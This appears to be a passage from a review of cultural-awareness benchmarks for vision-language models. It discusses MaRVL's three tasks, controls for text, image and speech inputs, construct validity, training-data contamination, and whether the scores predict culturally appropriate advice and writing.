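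Across the 18 combinations of country and language, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered an average of 58.9% of the text questions, 56.4% of the image questions and 48.9% of the spoken questions (with a neutral accent for the English recordings). Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 60.5% on text and 52.2% on images, while GPT-4o averaged 60.2% and 55.9%, respectively.

Gemini scored 10 points lower on the spoken questions than on the text questions, which contain the same words. The loss must therefore come from the speech, not from missing cultural knowledge or a failure to recognise an object. Either Gemini processed the speech incorrectly or some of the recordings were poor. Zheng and colleagues checked every recording by hand, which makes the first explanation more likely.

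They also suggest that a local accent helps models by giving a clue to the culture in question, but their figures for Gemini offer little support for this. Gemini did better with the local accent for five countries and worse for three, and the average difference was 0.4 points.

Pictures sometimes raised scores. Gemini answered 60.8% of the image questions about Singapore correctly in Tamil, compared with 52.4% of the text versions, and GPT-4o showed a similar difference. A model that reads Tamil poorly may be able to make up for it with the picture. The image score is therefore hard to interpret, because a picture can still make the question harder for a model that reads the language well.

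The differences between languages could be much larger. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 56.2% of the text questions about Mongolia correctly in English, but only 19.0% in Mongolian. The questions and answers were the same, so the model had clearly learned many facts that it could not use in Mongolian. A test only in Mongolian would have greatly underestimated its knowledge of the country.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for correct answers that models gave without the necessary knowledge. The local teams had written down the facts needed for each question, and a language model checked whether the tested models' explanations matched them. For the three commercial models, between 5% and 20% of the correct answers had an explanation that contradicted or left out a necessary fact. The models may have known some of the facts they left out, so these figures are best read as upper limits on how often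 they answered correctly without the necessary knowledge.

The researchers took 232 multi-step questions that Claude Sonnet 4 had answered wrongly in English and split each into three to eight simpler ones. In 62.1% of cases, Claude got at least one of the simpler questions wrong, so it was missing a fact. In 35.3%, it got them all right and could then answer the original question given those answers. In the remaining 2.6%, it also got them all right but still answered the original question wrongly. More than a third of the original errors were therefore failures to retrieve or combine facts that Claude could supply when asked about them separately.

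A picture can also interfere with reasoning after a model has recognised what it shows. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B correctly identified a statue of Guan Yu, a Chinese general whom many people worship as a god, but then made several false statements about him. It made no such errors on the text version. Zheng and colleagues removed the picture once the model had described it, so the model had to continue from its description. This corrected 19 of 50 similar cases.

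The researchers chose those 50 cases because the model got them wrong with the picture and right without it. Almost any change to the input might have corrected a few, and they report no comparison with another change. Still, the model's own description was enough for it to reach the right answer in the 19 cases, so its original errors there cannot have come from failing to recognise the object.

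### Controls for the three original tasks

Cao and colleagues report no runs of this kind. Their three tasks use different inputs, but they differ in too many ways to serve as controls for one another. Culture tag selection, for example, unlike pairwise captioning, omits the name of the concept, uses an English prompt, and has the model choose an answer instead of writing one. If GPT-4V had done well on one task and badly on the other, any of these differences could have been the reason.

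For caption classification, a run without the pictures would reveal almost nothing, because MaRVL's captioning rule already limits a model that ignores them to about 50% accuracy. A run with the pictures but no sentence would be more useful. If GPT-4V scored well above 50% without the sentence, it would have to be either using some regularity in the pictures, such as writers' tendency to write captions that are true of the most similar pairs, or drawing on MaRVL answers it had seen in training.

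Caption classification also needs paired questions for the captions that require cultural knowledge. For the caption about a mandarin duck pot, a tester could ask the model in text how many compartments the pot has, then ask it to pick out the pot from photographs of several hotpots. If the model passes both tests but misjudges the caption, it probably has trouble with the other details in the caption or with comparing two pictures. The tester should ask everything in both Chinese and a careful English translation, a comparison that Cao and colleagues lacked.

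Pairwise captioning is the task that most needs a run without the pictures. A tester could give GPT-4V only the Turkish word for "basketball" and ask it to caption two imaginary photographs. If it again mentioned the Turkish national team, the mention in its original caption would be poor evidence that it had recognised the players. A second run could keep the pictures but omit the name of the concept, to show how much of the cultural vocabulary depended on the prompt. Without the name, a model might still write *döner*, or it might write only "meat on a rotisserie".

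In culture tag selection, a run without the pictures would show which tag a model chooses by default, which would help to interpret GPT-4V's false positive rate of 20.7%. The tester could then give the name of the concept instead of the pictures, and separately ask the model to name what the pictures show. A model that links the words "Qixi Festival" with China, but chooses the wrong tag for the photographs, has the knowledge and probably failed to recognise the festival. If it chooses the right tag but calls the festival a wedding, it must have used some other clue or guessed.

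## Whether these tasks measure cultural knowledge

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Cao and colleagues present their three tasks as a test of cultural awareness. The scores support that description only if the items are a fair sample of the culture, the score depends on knowledge of the culture, and that knowledge carries over to what the model does outside the test.

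A test can fail on these points without its makers noticing. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) audits NormAd, a text-only test of whether models know which everyday behaviour is acceptable in 75 countries. A model reads a short story and answers "yes", "no" or "neither". For the "neither" items, the test's designers paired the story with a social rule from a different culture, so "neither" means that the rule does not apply. But one version of the prompt names only the country and omits the rule. In that version, seven models got an average of 4.8% of the "neither" items right. A model cannot tell that a rule is irrelevant without seeing it, however much it knows about the culture, so the low score is not evidence that the models lack cultural knowledge.

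Singh and colleagues then asked separately whether the rule applied and whether the behaviour was acceptable, which NormAd had combined in a single score. With only the country's name, balanced accuracy was about 52% on whether the rule applied and 77% on acceptability, where guessing gives 50%. Caption classification has the same weakness, because a single true-or-false answer depends on reading, counting and cultural knowledge.

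### Whether the items represent a culture

Anthropologists mostly treat culture as something people do, change and argue about, rather than a list of facts a group shares. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, which criticises 20 well-known text benchmarks. They object to treating a country as a culture, letting a few annotators stand for a whole population, and taking the majority's answer as the truth where people disagree. Their review excludes image tests, but the objections also apply to MaRVL, which treats a language, rather than a country, as a culture.

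A small calculation shows what the voting can do. Five people named the concepts for each of MaRVL's languages, and a concept needed at least two votes. Suppose that a tenth of a language's speakers share some tradition, that all of them would name it, and that nobody else would. If the five people are a random sample, the chance that at least two of them belong to this group is

$$1 - 0.9^5 - 5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.08.$$

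The test would therefore miss the tradition about 92% of the time. A larger panel would not help if a concept still needed two-fifths of the votes, because the minority would then almost never reach that threshold. The rule excludes one person's odd choices, but also most of what distinguishes one group of Swahili speakers from another.

Majority votes can also hide disagreement about a single picture. In NormViz, the test with the koi plates, three annotators from the country in question judged each pair, and Yerukola and colleagues kept only pairs with a majority label. If 60% of a country's people find a gesture rude and 40% find it harmless, most of three randomly chosen annotators will call it harmless about 35% of the time. Either way, the model gets no credit for indicating that opinions differ. AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep such pairs in the data and mark them as disputed.

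Labels can also become outdated. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of culturally sensitive advice in six Asia-Pacific locales, gives the example of an item that is harmless elsewhere but unsafe in Singapore, which bans importing e-cigarettes. It recommends treating agreement with its labels as agreement with one sample of people at one time, and describes a plan to collect new labels periodically. MaRVL's photographs of drums and dining rooms will become outdated more slowly than labels based on a law, but they still show what a few people considered typical in 2021.

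Defenders of these tests accept much of this. Yerukola and colleagues describe the country as a practical starting point and call it a meaningful proxy because its people share some history and experience. AlKhamissi and colleagues agree that the nation can remain a useful category if it is one layer among several. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) makes a more ambitious defence, proposing to define cultural intelligence as a set of core capabilities and to measure each with many indicators, which researchers can keep adding to. On this view, nobody should expect MaRVL to represent Indonesian culture by itself, because it is only one indicator among many.

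Combining several tests is a reasonable answer to the complaint that any single test is narrow, but it works less well if the tests share a fault. For example, if ten tests all drop minority answers, the combined result will lack them too.

### What pictures mean to people

Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism, which would apply even if the items were a perfect sample. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models*, they argue that tests should cover what images mean to people, and that current ones mostly cover only what images show. They draw on visual cultural studies, their name for the overlap of cultural studies, visual studies and semiotics (the study of signs). Three of these researchers, Li, Karamolegkou and Hershcovich, also worked on the GPT-4V study.

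Yadav and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a Philippine rice cake from CVQA, a set of questions about pictures from many countries. The CVQA questions cover the cake's name and when people usually sell it. The researchers would also ask whether it has religious significance, who typically makes or eats it, and whether it comes from a home kitchen, a street stall or a factory. They want people from the culture to help decide which questions matter, instead of only labelling pictures for outsiders.

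They borrow a scheme from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who divided the reading of an image into three levels. In MaRVL's Good Friday photographs, the first level is seeing a person carrying a large wooden cross in front of a crowd. The second is recognising the scene as a Good Friday procession. The third and deepest is understanding what the procession expresses about the participants' beliefs and history, such as why they re-enact the events of Good Friday in the street as well as remembering them in church.

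Caption classification mostly tests the lowest level, though captions that depend on a cultural term test the middle one. Pairwise captioning gives the model the name "Good Friday", so the model doesn't have to reach the middle level on its own. It could interpret the scene in its caption, but one sentence leaves little room for that, and the raters did not score interpretation separately. Culture tag selection requires the model to match the scene to a culture, but not to understand what the scene means. A model could therefore score perfectly on all three tasks without knowing why anyone carries the cross.

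Yadav and colleagues also believe that current models are good at the literal level and rarely reach the symbolic one. Their position paper has no experiments, though Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in art critiques. The harder problem is turning the proposal into a test. In one suggested item, a model is given a picture of a white dove and must pick the caption that conveys the cultural meaning, either "A white bird in flight" or one about a dove symbolising peace at a peace rally. A model could answer without the picture, because only one caption mentions a symbol. Yadav and colleagues also describe the dove as a universal sign of peace, which fits poorly with their argument that meaning depends on the viewer.

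The usual reply is that a model must recognize what a photograph shows before it can explain its meaning, so a model that mistakes a religious procession for a protest march cannot explain the procession's religious meaning. Recognition is also easier to score, because people agree far more about what a photograph shows than about what it means. Yadav and colleagues call the existing datasets "a valuable starting point". Nikandrou and colleagues provide good evidence that recognition matters in practice. They found that models shown a photograph of an object failed to produce facts about it that they could produce when given its name.

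This reply justifies the tests but limits what a high score shows. If recognition is necessary for understanding, a model that fails to recognise a procession probably doesn't understand it, but a model that does recognise it may still not understand it. So the tasks are better at revealing a lack of cultural awareness than at establishing its presence, provided that a low score comes from a failure of recognition.

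### Weak Swahili or weak knowledge of East Africa

These tasks often don't measure cultural knowledge. Cao and colleagues conclude in their abstract that GPT-4V does worse in low-resource languages, but their list of contributions refers to challenges in "low-resource cultures". These are separate claims. A Swahili speaker from Mombasa may score poorly on a test in Norwegian because of the language, even though she knows what a *leso* is.

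GPT-4V scored 64.8% on the Swahili items in Cao and colleagues' run and 81.0% in Song and colleagues', though its knowledge of East African life was presumably the same both times. A reader who had seen only the lower score might have blamed that knowledge, GPT-4V's Swahili or both, and could not have told from the score alone which explanation was right.

*Culture is Everywhere* (2025) argues that a performance gap between two languages can come from a lack of cultural competence, from properties of the language itself, or from an inseparable mix of both. It cites work in which image generators did worse in some languages even on common concepts with no particular cultural content. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) reports that models in the CVQA work did worse in local languages than in English, even on questions about the local culture. If missing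 cultural knowledge caused this gap, asking in English should not have improved the results.

In the test of Igbo culture by Uzor and colleagues, most models did no better when the questions were in English, so the main obstacle there was probably missing knowledge rather than language. Researchers have to check which of the two is the main obstacle for each language and test.

Liu and colleagues' 2021 comparison of MaRVL and NLVR2 items in Chinese and English offers a template for separating weak language skills from unfamiliar content. If a model scored low on both sets in Swahili but not in English, that would suggest weak Swahili. Low scores on the MaRVL items in both languages, with good scores on the NLVR2 items, would suggest unfamiliar content. GPT-4V's English score on the Swahili items depends on machine translation, so an error caused by a mistranslated word could be mistaken for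 a gap in knowledge.

### Whether GPT-4V had seen the answers

A high score can also come from contamination, where a model's training data included the test, rather than from cultural knowledge. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. MaRVL has been public since 2021, and Cao and colleagues raised the possibility of contamination for GPT-4V but did not test for it.

MaRVL's captioning rule provides some protection, because a model that had memorised only the captions would gain nothing. It would have to remember which pictures went with which answer. If it did so for a share $c$ of the items, and its accuracy on the rest was $a$, its score would be

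$$S = c + (1 - c)\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{S - c}{1 - c}.$$

GPT-4V averaged 66.8% in Cao and colleagues' run. If it had memorised a tenth of the items and answered all of those correctly, its accuracy on the rest would be 63.1%, or 58.5% if it had memorised a fifth.

The indirect evidence of contamination is mixed. GPT-4V did worse when Song and colleagues translated the captions into English. It may have memorised the original wording, but loss of meaning in translation would explain the drop equally well. GPT-4V also lost 15 points when the prompt changed, which would be unlikely if it had memorised many of the answers. Heavy contamination therefore seems unlikely for GPT-4V, but a small amount would be hard to detect.

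Culture tag selection is more vulnerable to memorization. The right tag is the same for every picture in one language's part of the dataset, so a model has much less to remember. The photographs also come from the open web, so even if OpenAI had kept MaRVL out of the training data, GPT-4V could have seen them beside their original captions, and a page about a Chinese wedding, for example, would supply the tag. Pairwise captioning is probably the least affected, because a model that recited MaRVL's captions could at best have tied with them in the ratings.

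A tester could check caption classification for contamination without collecting new photographs. The eight photographs used with each caption can form 28 pairs, of which MaRVL uses four. A native speaker could judge whether the caption is true of some of the other 24. A model that did much better on the published pairs than on comparable new ones would probably have memorized the answers. The same check for culture tag selection would require new photographs.

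### Whether the scores predict anything else

People mostly care about cultural awareness because of what a model will do for them, such as suggest a suitable gift or write a story that a child in Lagos would find familiar. No published study appears to test whether scores on Cao and colleagues' three tasks predict how well a model does such things. The nearest evidence comes from tests of norms, advice and writing.

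The low NormViz scores could come from misreading the pictures or misjudging the behaviour in them. On average, 12 models got 18.5% of pairs right with the pictures alone, 27.5% with a written description beside each picture, and 32.4% with the description alone. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that both are barriers, and that judging the behaviour is the harder one.

The size of the visual barrier is uncertain because the descriptions help with more than vision. They were the prompts used to make or find the pictures, for example a pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice, so they include the detail that matters and omit irrelevant ones such as the tablecloth. Yerukola and colleagues therefore call these results generous upper bounds. The models still failed on most pairs with this help, which strengthens their other conclusion.

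Training the small model Qwen3-VL-4B on 64,000 generated images raised its score from 14.9% to 27.7%, above the best untrained model, although the training data excluded the norms in the test. The model may have learned related norms. It may also have learned how the test distinguishes "meaningful" from "neutral", in which case part of its low initial score had little to do with culture.

Advice requires the model to bring up a norm that the user hasn't asked about. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with CROSS. In one example, a user wants to buy a glass gift for a colleague in Iran and attaches a photograph of wine glasses. The question is harmless without the picture. To answer well, a model has to recognise the glasses, know that alcohol is illegal in Iran, and tell the user. GPT-4o, which did very well on the recognition questions in CROPE, showed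 awareness of the relevant norm in only 20.3% of its English replies on the larger part of CROSS.

A few models have scores on both MaRVL and one of these tests. Li and colleagues' *VFA* reports MaRVL scores of 78.3% for Pangea-7B and 53.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In CROSS, Pangea showed awareness of the norm in 7.7% of its English replies and Qwen in 9.1%, and both were at 4.4% in local languages. Pangea's 25-point lead on MaRVL therefore brought no visible advantage in giving advice. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also did relatively well on norms despite its near-chance MaRVL score, coming second of all the models on NormViz with 23.0%. Two models are weak evidence, however, particularly as Qwen's MaRVL score may reflect unusable replies and both models were close to zero on CROSS.

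Poor recognition can make a model appear to follow cultural norms. Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed awareness in 2.9% of its English replies but complied with the norm in 25.6%. Qiu and colleagues inspected such replies and found that the model had not recognised what was in the picture, so it made no specific suggestion that could offend anyone.

Text-only studies more cleanly separate knowing a cultural norm from acting on it. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,021 taboos, such as giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. It tests models by asking about each taboo directly and by hiding it in an innocent-looking request. In English, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo and still gave an offensive answer in 68.2% of cases. Recognition made almost no difference to how often it answered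 safely, which was about 29% of the time when it recognised the taboo and 27% when it did not, calculated from the published shares.

A weakness of that comparison is that the criterion for recognising a taboo was probably lenient. GPT-4o-mini supposedly recognised 95% of the taboos but got only 76% of the direct questions right, so some of the "known" taboos may have been lucky guesses. Comparing different models avoids this problem. Across the 12 models He and colleagues tested in English, those with higher scores on the direct questions tended to give fewer offensive answers (a correlation of −0.43), but only because of PolyLM-13B, which was worst at both. Without it the correlation is −0.01, although with 11 models the true value could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6.

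*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) suggests one reason for the gap. In English conversations, models reliably worked out a user's cultural background from hints but did not adapt their answers to it unless the prompt explicitly guided them to reason about it. The failure would then come partly from not attending to the user, which a recognition test cannot detect.

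Results for writing are similar. On multiple-choice questions about Igbo culture, the open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 89.9%. When it had to write its own answers to 59 questions, only 3.4% were fully correct. Some of this gap exists because writing an answer is harder than choosing one, but a developer who saw only the first score would have badly overestimated the model.

Researchers have compared the stories models write with surveys of national values, not with recognition scores. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (Bhatt and Diaz, 2024) found only weak correlations between how much the texts models wrote for different countries differed and how much those countries' values differed. Mukherjee and Ghosh found much the same for stories based on pictures. It is unclear how strong a correlation to expect, because children's stories about kindness written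 for two countries could be similar even if the countries' attitudes to authority differ.

A proper test of the link would compare many models on many tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this for 53 models and 56 general benchmarks, using two ideas from social science. Tests of the same property should rank models similarly (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). Many benchmarks did poorly. Safety tests of the same concept often ranked models differently, and tests of knowledge agreed with tests of reasoning about as well as with one another. In some cases, a shared answer format mattered more to agreement than a shared subject. The study included only benchmarks that use English or Latin characters, which rules out much of MaRVL.

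The same method would suit the three tasks, with one precaution. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so a correlation between MaRVL and NormViz could reflect general ability. If $x$ is the MaRVL score, $y$ the NormViz score and $g$ the score on a general test such as NLVR2, the correlation that remains after allowing for $g$ is

$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}.$$

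MaRVL and NormViz could correlate at 0.6 even if MaRVL doesn't measure cultural knowledge. Suppose each also correlates at 0.8 with NLVR2, an English test about subjects such as acorns and pugs. The correlation that remains after controlling for NLVR2 is (0.60 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about −0.1. MaRVL would then predict how well a model judges social norms only because it measures the model's general ability, and NLVR2 would predict this better.
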